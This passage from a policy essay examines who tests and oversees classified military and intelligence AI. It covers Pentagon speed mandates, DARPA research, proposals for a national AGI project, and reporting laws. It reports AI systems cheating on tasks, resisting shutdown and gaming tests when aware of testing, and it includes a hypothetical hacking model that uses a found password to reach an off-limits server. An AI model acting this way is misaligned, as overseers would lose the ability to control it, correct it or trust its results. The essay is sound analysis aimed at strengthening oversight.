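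But insiders who know more about the targets may not know more about the model. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said "We want access to all the models", but DiMolfetta notes that "access" could mean anything from using a model through a company's own service to running a copy on government computers. If the agency used the company's service, it might be unable to examine the weights or learn how the company trained the model. The company could do both, but might never see what the agency uses the model for. Neither would then have the complete view that proponents attribute to insiders.

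Even complete access would not make the testers independent. In the White House memorandum, Trump makes commanders and agency heads responsible for seeing that AI respects the law and civil liberties, and also tells agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay". A tester who works for one of these officials may have to tell a superior who wants a tool this month that it needs another three months of work. However honest and able the tester is, the superior can overrule the finding, narrow the next test or transfer the tester, and secrecy makes it unlikely that anyone outside will hear about it.

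CAISI's director, Chris Fall, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential when he announced the company agreements, Nextgov/FCW reports. CAISI is independent of the companies whose models it tests, but it belongs to the same executive branch as the agencies that want to use them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". When a programme is secret, the public has little except that faith to rely on. The testing may be excellent, but outsiders have no way to tell whether it is.

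### Delay costs lives and advantage

The Pentagon makes this argument most bluntly in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a January memorandum from Hegseth. He calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and one of his projects is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". If outside review took six months, reviewers would often be approving models that the military already wanted to replace.

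Hegseth gives no example of a delay that led to deaths, but one is easy to imagine. A team that defends a military network with last year's model may miss a flaw that an intruder finds with this year's. Trump also writes in the White House memorandum that AI can protect troops and allow precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. If he is right, people may die because a good system arrived late as well as because a bad one arrived early, but investigators are likely to notice only the deaths caused by the bad system.

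A slow review could also leave an agency using an older model that behaves worse than newer ones. CNAS notes that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a strong tendency to cheat on tasks to get a high score, and that both companies' later models were more capable and misbehaved less. But newer models do not always behave better, as Grok 4's resistance to shutdown showed.

Hegseth mentions testing only twice in the strategy. He does so once when describing Swarm Forge, a project in which combat units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with AI, and once in an order to "eliminate blockers to" a list that includes data sharing, test and evaluation, contracting, and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". It is unclear whether he wants to remove obstacles to testing or thinks testing is an obstacle, though the end of the list suggests the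 latter. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he gave much the same list in a speech and said "we are blowing up these barriers", which is ambiguous in the same way.

He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not in statute. It could therefore cancel a test that exists only in Pentagon policy, but not one that Congress has ordered.

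Hegseth relies mainly on field use to find problems. Operators get the models early, report back "within days not years", and receive frequent updates. This should work well for faults that annoy operators, such as a planning tool that keeps crashing or invents road names, but it would work badly for a model that pleases them while pursuing the wrong aim, because they would have nothing to report.

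Officials are to measure how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and its "mission impact". Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* says the department measures success "not by reliability or performance" but by the rate of adoption. This criticism is slightly unfair, since mission impact is a kind of performance. But the strategy's unclassified text includes no measure of how often a model disobeys, though its classified annex may be stricter.

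Official language became more careful in June. In the White House memorandum, Trump calls for "rigorous" testing and requires AI systems to be steerable. He defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what alignment researchers want and much clearer than Hegseth's undefined "alignment". Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum and Executive Order 14409 as a more cautious stance. But Trump also complains in the memorandum that earlier administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy".

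Jackie Singh, a security writer, objects in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (2026) that Hegseth takes the race for granted. Singh argues that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning, so the figures come from people who profit from them. Hegseth's comparison also depends on the size of two risks, which he doesn't estimate.

Even if the race is real, it rewards whoever worries least about hidden faults. Hegseth has officials rank many of the department's AI projects by speed and impact, with monthly reports to his deputy. A project leader who spends six weeks looking for misalignment falls behind those who don't, and has little to show for it if the search finds nothing. Those who skip the search may have changed jobs before a fault appears. Governments racing each other are also tempted to skip it, and if both sides rush, they may end up with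 unreliable systems and no advantage. CNAS, which supports the Pentagon's urgency, expects the decisive edge to go to whoever can field reliable systems.

Outside checks need not take as long as people who make this argument assume. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can volunteer to give the government access to qualifying models up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. Hegseth's deadline is 30 days after public release, so testers could have two months with a participating company's model before then. They could also continue testing after the military had started using it for low-stakes work. Delay is a stronger objection in an emergency, or when an agency retrains a model every few days, but it doesn't justify ruling out outside review for a tool that an agency plans to use for years.

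### Operators want weapons that obey

Armed forces have their own reasons to want AI that follows orders. A hacking agent that spread from a military server to a hospital could expose the operation, provoke a diplomatic crisis and waste an exploit that took months to develop. Commanders have little use for a weapon that flatters them or sometimes ignores their orders, whereas a company may still make money from a chatbot with those faults.

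The official commitments predate the current enthusiasm for speed. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes. One, reliability, requires testing and monitoring across a system's intended uses. Another, governability, requires people to look for unintended consequences in advance and be able to deactivate the system. Trump likewise says in the White House memorandum that all national security AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

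Past accidents suggest this motive can produce real safety work. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, killing three allied service members. According to CNAS, incidents like these and the Patriot's failure to intercept a Scud at Dhahran drove decades of investment in testing that worked reasonably well for conventional software.

Defence agencies now pay for similar research on AI. The most relevant programme is AI Forge, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, runs with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out a research agenda for universities, which the agency drew up after a workshop with eight AI companies and AI chiefs from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The agenda treats misalignment as a practical problem. It distinguishes cases where the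 objective fails to capture what people wanted from cases where the objective is right but the model learns the wrong goal, as the agent in the coin game did.

One of its projects would build sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an AI agent can do, on the assumption that the agent may not be trustworthy. Another would find ways to correct an agent, or take away its tools, while it works. A third would improve testing itself. DARPA concedes that capable agents can "game" today's tests if they learn they are being tested, and that the results do not credibly predict real-world performance. It wants testers to change conditions suddenly, probe for deception and "goal drift", and estimate the risk of rare catastrophes as well as average performance. *Off Target* had asked for much of this three months earlier. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, welcomed the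 programme as a crucial step towards getting alignment research into military use.

Other defence programmes are less directly about misalignment. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* describes a search for mathematical guarantees of what a model can and cannot do. The agency complains that current tests resemble quizzes for people, and that a model may answer differently if someone rewords the question. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes another programme, which tries to combine neural networks, which are versatile but hard to explain, with automated reasoning, whose steps people can check.

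ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* reports that SABER is setting up a team to attack AI in autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that could enter service within one to three years. But DARPA's *HR001125S0009 SABER* focuses on models that interpret data, such as those that recognise a tank in an image, so it would reveal little about an agent that plans its own attacks. *BENGAL*, from the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, looks for weaknesses in language models and for ways to deal with them, so that analysts can use the models safely to summarise intelligence.

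All this is evidence that officials take reliability seriously, but most of it shows only what they intend to do. In June 2026, AI Forge was still asking universities to register their interest. DARPA says industry has left these problems "underfunded and under-explored" because solving them brings no immediate profit. If the methods sought in the agenda do not exist yet, testers inside government cannot be using them on the models that agencies already run.

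An operator's motive also helps only with faults the operator can see. The Patriot failures left wreckage and dead soldiers, so it was clear that something had gone wrong. The robotic arm that only appeared to grasp objects would have satisfied anyone who judged it through the camera, however much they wanted it to work. A hacking tool could mislead its operators similarly. CNAS warns that a misaligned model might store passwords or secure lasting access to other systems in order to act later. Human hackers do both on ordinary missions, so a commander who saw a model do the same might think it was doing its job well.

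Wanting obedience may even make such a fault harder to find. A commander who has used a model successfully for a year has good reason to trust it, and will probably see less need to pay for another search. AI Forge is partly an attempt to solve this problem by having university researchers lead its projects. It offers the researchers frontier models and the computing power to study them, but its agenda includes no promise of access to the classified systems where hidden faults would matter.

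## Proposals for a government-run AI project and who would check it

Agencies today mostly adapt private companies' models, and outsiders can often test a public version of the same model. If a government built the most advanced AI itself, or took over the companies that build it, there might be no public version to test. Since 2024 several people have proposed such a project, usually comparing it to the Manhattan Project. They write at length about spies and computing power, but much less about who would test the AI for misalignment or who could order the work to stop.

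### Aschenbrenner's Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government-run project in June 2024, in *IV. The Project*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, arguing that it would never let a start-up control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. He expected the AI companies to "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) form a joint venture with the cloud providers and the government, rather than be nationalised outright. They would work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave.

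Aschenbrenner seems to leave the testing to the project's own staff. He imagines its leaders deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months when alignment measurements are ambiguous, there are signs that the next generation of models might go wrong, and intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights. But those leaders also have the job "to build AGI, and to build it fast", which gives them a reason to avoid delays.

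Aschenbrenner wants some outside control. He notes that even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and argues that this time Congress should be involved and the Senate should confirm key officials. Senators could then question the project's leaders before they started, but confirmation alone would not entitle anyone to read the test results afterwards. Aschenbrenner also trusts older safeguards, such as the courts, and generals who refuse illegal orders. These can restrain a person who abuses the system, but they don't help if the model is misaligned and nobody has noticed. He admits that "scarcely any attention" has gone into how the checks and balances would work.

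The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI fired him for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document. In the government-run Project he describes, the government could prosecute a researcher who did the same with a classified document, so the Project might lose this kind of outside review.

### The Commission's recommendation and Gladstone's plan

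That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made 32 recommendations in its annual report. The first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as MeriTalk reported. The Commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX rating" that would put the project's orders at the front of suppliers' queues. Martina and Tong (2024) wrote for Reuters that the Commission stressed partnerships with private companies but gave no specific investment strategy.

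None of the recommendations mentions testing AI for safety or alignment. The Commission did not say who would run the programme or how secret it would be, so readers had to infer both from the words "Manhattan Project".

The case for urgency was also open to question. The Obsolete Newsletter's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* argued that the Commission wanted a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which makes Maven.

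Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, offered a much more detailed plan. They run Gladstone AI, a consultancy, and spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They think superintelligence may be impossible to control, and that an AI weapon is useless if it behaves unpredictably. They want the project to assess its best control techniques before deciding which capabilities to develop and when, but to balance this against "an imperative for speed". The project would therefore judge its own safety work while racing China.

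Harris and Harris also want mechanisms like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. This is an odd model, because the US president alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons, as Gibbons (2026) explains in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Procedures lower down stop a rogue officer from firing a missile, but nobody can formally veto the president.

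Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is a useful warning against giving one person so much responsibility. She sees the same problem at AI companies, whose heads decide when to release their models. A government project would move that decision from a chief executive to a president, and might still give no one else the power to refuse. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. An AI project could similarly require an independent tester's consent before each large training run.

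Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies also mislead AI policy in some ways. Nuclear weapons do harm directly, whereas she expects AI to do harm later, when people misuse a model that a company has released. That difference is smaller for a secret hacking model, because the state that owns it also uses it.

### What has happened since 2024

According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, by May 2026 most of Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology had come true or were on track, but most of his political proposals had not been carried out. The companies had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and the government had not created the project using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry. Some of his deadlines run to 2028, so he may still turn out to be right.

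The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has turned to other subjects. In 2025 it urged Congress to fund a quantum technology initiative, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). One chapter of the Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers China's efforts to control every layer of AI technology, but no chapter title mentions an American AGI project.

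The closest thing to an official Manhattan Project for AI is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. That November, President Trump launched the mission with an executive order that made the same comparison. The department is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, train models on that data, and use AI agents to automate research. Companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to take part.

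The stated goal of the Genesis Mission is to speed up science, not to build AGI. Much of its work can be public, but some will probably be classified because three of the Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear weapons. In the executive order, Trump sets security requirements and asks for annual progress reports, but does not assign anyone to test the models for misalignment. The energy secretary is in charge and could presumably stop the work.

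Otherwise the government has steered private companies without owning them, through contracts, voluntary testing and occasional restrictions, such as the White House limits that cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5. It came closest to a general slowdown in September 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the events. A researcher's public resignation from Anthropic went viral, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the industry to slow down. Companies also disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside systems, including government websites, during tests. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go more slowly, and OpenAI also suspended training of its most advanced models. On 29 September leading executives signed a safety accord with Trump, who had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month.

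The accord is voluntary, so the companies kept control. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two bills that would have imposed binding safeguards. A company can therefore pause or resume training without the government's permission. In the meantime, CAISI and outside researchers can test some of its models, which would be harder under Aschenbrenner's plan. But a pause in training does not affect the models that agencies already run in secret.

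Some people want the state to own the AI companies instead. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the industry outright, from "soft" versions, in which it takes shares or profits. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of each large AI company. Trump administration officials have reportedly held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or splitting profits.

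Thierer opposes all of this. He argues that officials would choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop, and that these choices are better left to competition. He is mainly worried about innovation and freedom, but his argument also applies to safety. If officials committed the country to one way of training models and that method had a hidden flaw, there might be no developed alternative. A government that owned half a company would also lose money whenever its own testers delayed a product. Thierer would rather rely on general taxes and regulations, but general regulations often exempt military and intelligence AI, so his solution would do little about secret systems.

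In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls for the government to seize AI companies under the Defense Production Act without paying for them. He considers AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few rich men, and objects that the industry is embedding itself in the "Security State". Seizing the companies would remove the owners' profit motive, but it would also give their models to the same government whose security agencies worry him. Seizure would not by itself determine who tests the models or who sees the results.

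### The safety case for a single project

Companies competing to build superintelligence have the same reason to skimp on safety as Pentagon project leaders who are ranked on speed. Aschenbrenner thinks companies might want to "spend some of our lead" over China on safety, but could do so only if they all slowed down together. A single project would have no American competitor.

More developers also means more chances for a disastrous mistake. If five companies each had an independent 5% chance of building a dangerously misaligned system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 23%. The real difference between five projects and one would be smaller, because companies that use similar methods tend to make the same mistakes, and because a single project would train more than one model.

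Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies a government project, because if China or North Korea stole the weights, it could ignore American safety precautions. He doubts that any private company could keep out a Chinese intelligence service that made the theft its top priority. Employees of leading AI companies told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights, and that executives at some companies had shut down researchers' calls for better security. These sources are anonymous, and Harris and Harris want a more secure national effort, so the claims warrant some caution, but public cases of theft and hacking make them plausible.

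*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, examines whether a merger would bring these benefits. Forethought agrees that it would probably reduce racing among Western developers. But teams inside the project could still compete, and the government might reduce racing among separate companies by regulating them. Competition can also help safety, since companies publish safety research partly to look more responsible than their rivals.

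A merger could reduce racing with China. If the project pooled all the West's computing power and moved faster, the United States would have a longer lead and could pause later without losing it. However, China might pool its own resources in response, leaving the lead no longer than before. The US government might also find it politically difficult to pause after justifying the project by the need to beat China. The effect on security is similarly unclear. A single project would probably be harder to steal from, but it would also be a more attractive target. The government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies.

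Forethought's best guess is that centralising AI development in a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but the group is very uncertain about this. It puts the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put the risk at 50% and thought a single project would actually slow down might reasonably disagree.

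### The case against a single project

If only one developer did secret AI work, that work would lose outside scrutiny as well as competition. Rival companies know how to find faults in each other's models and have a commercial reason to publicise them. In the summer of 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic ran misalignment tests on each other's models and published the results. Forethought warns that a single project would leave fewer people with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, and would probably make it easier for someone to give a model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. An accidental flaw would also be easier to miss.

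Testers would also have fewer other models to compare the model with. If one company's model resists shutdown and four others do not, testers know the behaviour is avoidable. Testers who see only one family of models might assume that all advanced AI resists shutdown.

A national project might also use its models as weapons before it understood them. Harris and Harris say that any new capability that can give America more time should be "quickly and efficiently folded into offensive activities" against rival projects. Aschenbrenner would prioritise defence at first, but he too expects the project to be "integrally a defense project". If a model went straight from training to an operation against Chinese data centres, its testers would have little time to check whether it had learned the wrong aim. It would already have access to real networks, and its operators would have a strong reason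 to keep using it.

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. For the sake of argument, they accept supporters' belief that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage even over nuclear-armed rivals, and that other states know this. China would then see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against the data centres before the project was finished. Better security would not solve the problem, because if China couldn't keep up by stealing the research, it would have more reason to attack.

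They think the same assumptions make the winner more likely to lose control of its own system. To gain a decisive advantage, a state's AI would have to improve extremely fast, because otherwise rivals would have time to catch up or interfere. But fast improvement would leave little time to develop methods of control, and methods that worked on one model might fail on a far more capable successor. Both sides would be tempted to move resources from safety to capabilities. Like Kokotajlo, they fear that even if the state kept control of its AI, the few people in charge would have enormous power over their own country.

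Katzke and Futerman think an AI race between two countries is a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. Many people assume it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a country thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will hold back. It can expect 10*p* points from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from racing, so holding back is better when *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11%. Even quite unreliable inspections could therefore give each country enough confidence to hold back.

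The numbers are only illustrative, and the conclusion depends on them. If a president thought that winning alone was worth 12 points, racing would be better whatever China did, and the countries would be back in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational government would build superintelligence. The government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. Misalignment tests could change the 10% estimate, so a project that tested its systems badly might also misjudge whether to race.

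More recent work reaches similar conclusions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

A treaty against superintelligence would do little about the offensive AI that agencies use now. Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they suggest separate agreements for cyberwarfare systems. Satellite images can show inspectors that a country is building an enormous data centre, but not whether a model inside it is misaligned.

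### Projects shared between governments

Several proposals would have governments develop AGI together. Aschenbrenner wants a coalition of democracies modelled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their work on nuclear weapons and not to use them against anyone else without each other's consent. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a highly secure institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores the best feasible version of such a project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English, though its author no longer plans to pursue the work.

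A joint project could bring in testers who do not all answer to the same government. British or Japanese specialists could inspect the weights of a mostly American system without depending on American generals for promotion, and their governments could object if the results were bad. They would not be fully independent, because their own countries would also be building and using the system. Allies might also hesitate to criticise the country that supplied most of the chips. A consent rule like the one in the Quebec Agreement would give allies more influence, especially if it covered training as well as use.

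### Central control without secrecy

The proposals differ at least as much in how they handle secrecy and testing as in who would own the AI.

| Proposal | Owner | Secrecy | Alignment tester | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's Project | Joint venture of companies and government | Very high | Apparently its own staff | Project leaders and their superiors |
| Commission's programme | Not specified | Not specified | Nobody named | Congress, through funding |
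| Gladstone's project | Government-backed; exact form open | Very high | The project itself | A chain of command like the nuclear one |
| Genesis Mission | Energy Department, with partners | Mixed | Nobody named in the order | Energy secretary or president |
| State direction, as in 2026 | Companies | High for classified uses | Companies, CAISI and some outsiders | Mostly the companies |
| Nationalisation | State, wholly or partly | Undecided | Undecided | The state, if it has control |
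| International project | Member governments | Probably high | Possibly several governments | Depends on the treaty |

Aschenbrenner and Gladstone treat central control and secrecy almost as a single choice, since both want a national project largely to keep secrets from China. The Commission encourages the same assumption by invoking the Manhattan Project. Some critics also combine the two. Katzke and Futerman assume that a racing government would work in secret, so part of their argument against a race is an argument against secrecy.

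A government can run a large project in public. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo programme as a model because it involved the whole of society. Apollo was also a centralised race against a rival. When a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967, senators questioned NASA in public, and Walter Mondale brought up an internal report, which NASA had not shared with Congress, criticising the spacecraft's main contractor. NASA redesigned the capsule and flew no astronauts for another 20 months, but still reached the Moon first.

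AI work can also be secret without central control. Eight competing companies have agreements to deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, and outsiders cannot inspect what any of them does there. Breaking up a national project would therefore not open it to outside review, though it would give the government several models to compare.

A project can keep some information more secret than the rest. It could protect its weights and training methods from theft and still publish how often its models disobeyed testers. An agency could do the same with a hacking tool.

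Forethought suggests two arrangements that would separate some of these powers. In the first, a central project would do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models almost as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Outsiders could then examine models similar to the most secret ones. In the second, several companies would keep building AI but would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. That body could halt the work but would not be responsible for finishing it. Forethought is less hopeful about checks on a single project, because it has seen no convincing account of what would stop the project from ignoring them once it had enough power.

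## Which oversight and reporting rules reach classified AI

The law largely determines who learns that a secret AI system has misbehaved. The argument that secrecy creates a blind spot assumes that outside checks on civilian AI do not reach military and intelligence work, and the legal texts mostly support that assumption. European rules exempt such work almost completely. California's law does not exempt it outright, but a state has no good way to receive a secret report. Rules for American security agencies do apply, though most concern reliability, legality or theft. No published rule now in force clearly requires anyone to report a misaligned model outside the executive branch.

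A hypothetical incident makes the rules easier to compare. A company tunes one of its frontier models to break into computer networks, and a military cyber unit of about 60 people tries it in a classified exercise. The model may attack any machine on a closed practice range. On the second night it finds an administrator's password in a configuration file and uses it to log in to a real supply server on the same base. It looks around for four minutes, then returns to the range and finishes its task. It harms nobody and breaks nothing. Two days later an engineer in the unit notices the login. Someone would have to investigate to find out the cause. It might be a plain error, if the model had no way of knowing that the server was off limits, or misalignment, if the model recognised the limit and ignored it because the password helped it win.

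### The European exemptions

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest exemption. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, preserves member states' powers over national security and excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "with or without modification" and "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so it covers contractors as well as armed forces, and commercial models retrained solely for these purposes. The article also excludes systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU only for these purposes.

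*Recital 24*, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives EU lawmakers' reasons for excluding military, defence and national security AI from the AI Act. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, and defence policy is subject to public international law. These reasons concern who may regulate military AI and don't imply that it needs less checking.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption a little. If an army and a police force shared the intrusion model, the police would probably have to follow the Act, but the army would not. The end of the same recital, reproduced by the data protection consultancy DATUREX, exempts military use of a system even if its maker sold it for civilian or police work. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the exception may have less effect than it seems to, partly because national security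 and public security are hard to tell apart.

The Act's wording may also leave a gap. The exemption covers AI "systems", but the Act puts separate duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, including reporting serious incidents. A company that sells a model to European businesses keeps those duties when an army starts using the same model. A lawyer could argue that the company must report a serious incident even if it happened on a military network. A defence ministry would answer that the first part of Article 2(3) protects national security from any such interference, and the Act does not settle the point. Either way, the login on the supply server would not have to be reported, because a serious incident under the Act involves something like a death, major damage or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

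The European Commission (2025) summarises three relevant exclusions from the AI treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. States need not apply the treaty to national security work, on the understanding that the work respects human rights law and democratic institutions. The treaty also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Matters of national defence "do not fall within the scope of the Convention" at all, so the exercise would be outside it.

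The national security clause in the Council of Europe's AI treaty includes a condition about human rights, so Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) goes slightly too far in calling it a "blanket exemption". But the clause also frees states from applying the treaty's oversight provisions to their secret work, so outsiders would struggle to check whether a state meets the condition.

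### State laws and secret networks

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no military exemption like the EU's. It requires the developer of a frontier model to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. These incidents include loss of control over a model, or unauthorised access to its weights, if someone dies or is injured as a result. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This last category covers misalignment even when nobody has been hurt.

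California's SB 53 is poorly suited to classified work. Only the developer has a duty to report incidents, so an agency that discovers one need not tell California. A model that deceived only the NSA officers using it might not count as a reportable incident, because the deception has to be aimed at the developer. The law also excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

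If a company does learn of a reportable incident on a classified network, SB 53 neither exempts the incident nor provides a procedure for classified reports. The company would have to send California a report that federal law forbids it to send in full, because the officials who would read it lack both the clearance and the need to know. Federal law prevails when the two conflict. SB 53 does not specify what the company should do then, so it might send an outline with the classified parts removed or conclude that it can send nothing.

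Even without the secrecy, the developer would not have to report the login to California, because it injured nobody and the model did not deceive its developer. The developer would also have had no duty to report it if the same model had strayed in the same way during an unclassified test at a bank. Secrecy makes little difference to mandatory reporting of incidents of this kind, because little is required for civilian AI either.

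New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York will give developers with annual revenue above $500 million 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Whether either law covers an event on a secret network depends first on how it defines an incident. But neither state can grant federal security clearances, so the lack of clearance would still limit reporting and audits, as it does in California. An auditor could still usefully ask how a company decides what to withhold as classified.

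When a model runs on a closed military network, its logs normally stay there, so the developer would often have nothing to withhold. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident may therefore never begin.

A federal law could avoid part of this problem. PYMNTS reports that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have released a draft bill that would make developers report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Commerce already tests models in classified settings through CAISI, so it has staff who could read a secret report. But it would still not learn of incidents from developers that were unable to report them.

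### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, from October 2024, came with a framework for AI in military and intelligence agencies. The framework banned some uses of AI. For uses it classed as high-impact, it required agencies to carry out risk assessments and tests and to keep inventories. President Trump cancelled the memorandum "and associated guidance" when he signed his own on 5 June 2026, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). That guidance presumably includes the framework. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

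When Trump signed the White House memorandum, much of the replacement had yet to be written. The memorandum gave the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems until 3 September to issue a policy on AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. The policy was to follow the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate", and a classified annex was due by the same date. An outsider therefore cannot rule out that a secret rule already requires someone to report an incident like the login, or check whether anyone obeys it.

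The new memorandum comes closer to covering misalignment than most of the rules here, because it requires AI systems to be steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". It is weaker on incidents, defining "AI incident response" as dealing with degraded performance or with lost or leaked data, whether the cause is deliberate or accidental. The intrusion model finished its task, perhaps faster because of the stolen password, so its performance did not degrade and a literal reader could conclude that there was no incident. The definition also has no effect yet, since the term appears nowhere else in the published text.

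Under the memorandum, test results stay inside government. Outsiders may see the agencies' standard test methods, which two White House officials review before publication "where appropriate". The memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

One clause might unintentionally lead companies to report faults in their models. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause reads like a response to the dispute with Anthropic, and its stated purpose is to keep models available to American forces. But a company that found a hidden fault in its model and wanted to retrain it would have to tell the government first, and waiting for approval could delay the repair.

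### The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary for LawAI, explains its requirements. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development starts, and a slightly different three must approve it again before anyone uses it in operations. The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under this standard, someone can assess the battlefield and decide to launch the weapon, which may then act without a person controlling each shot. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

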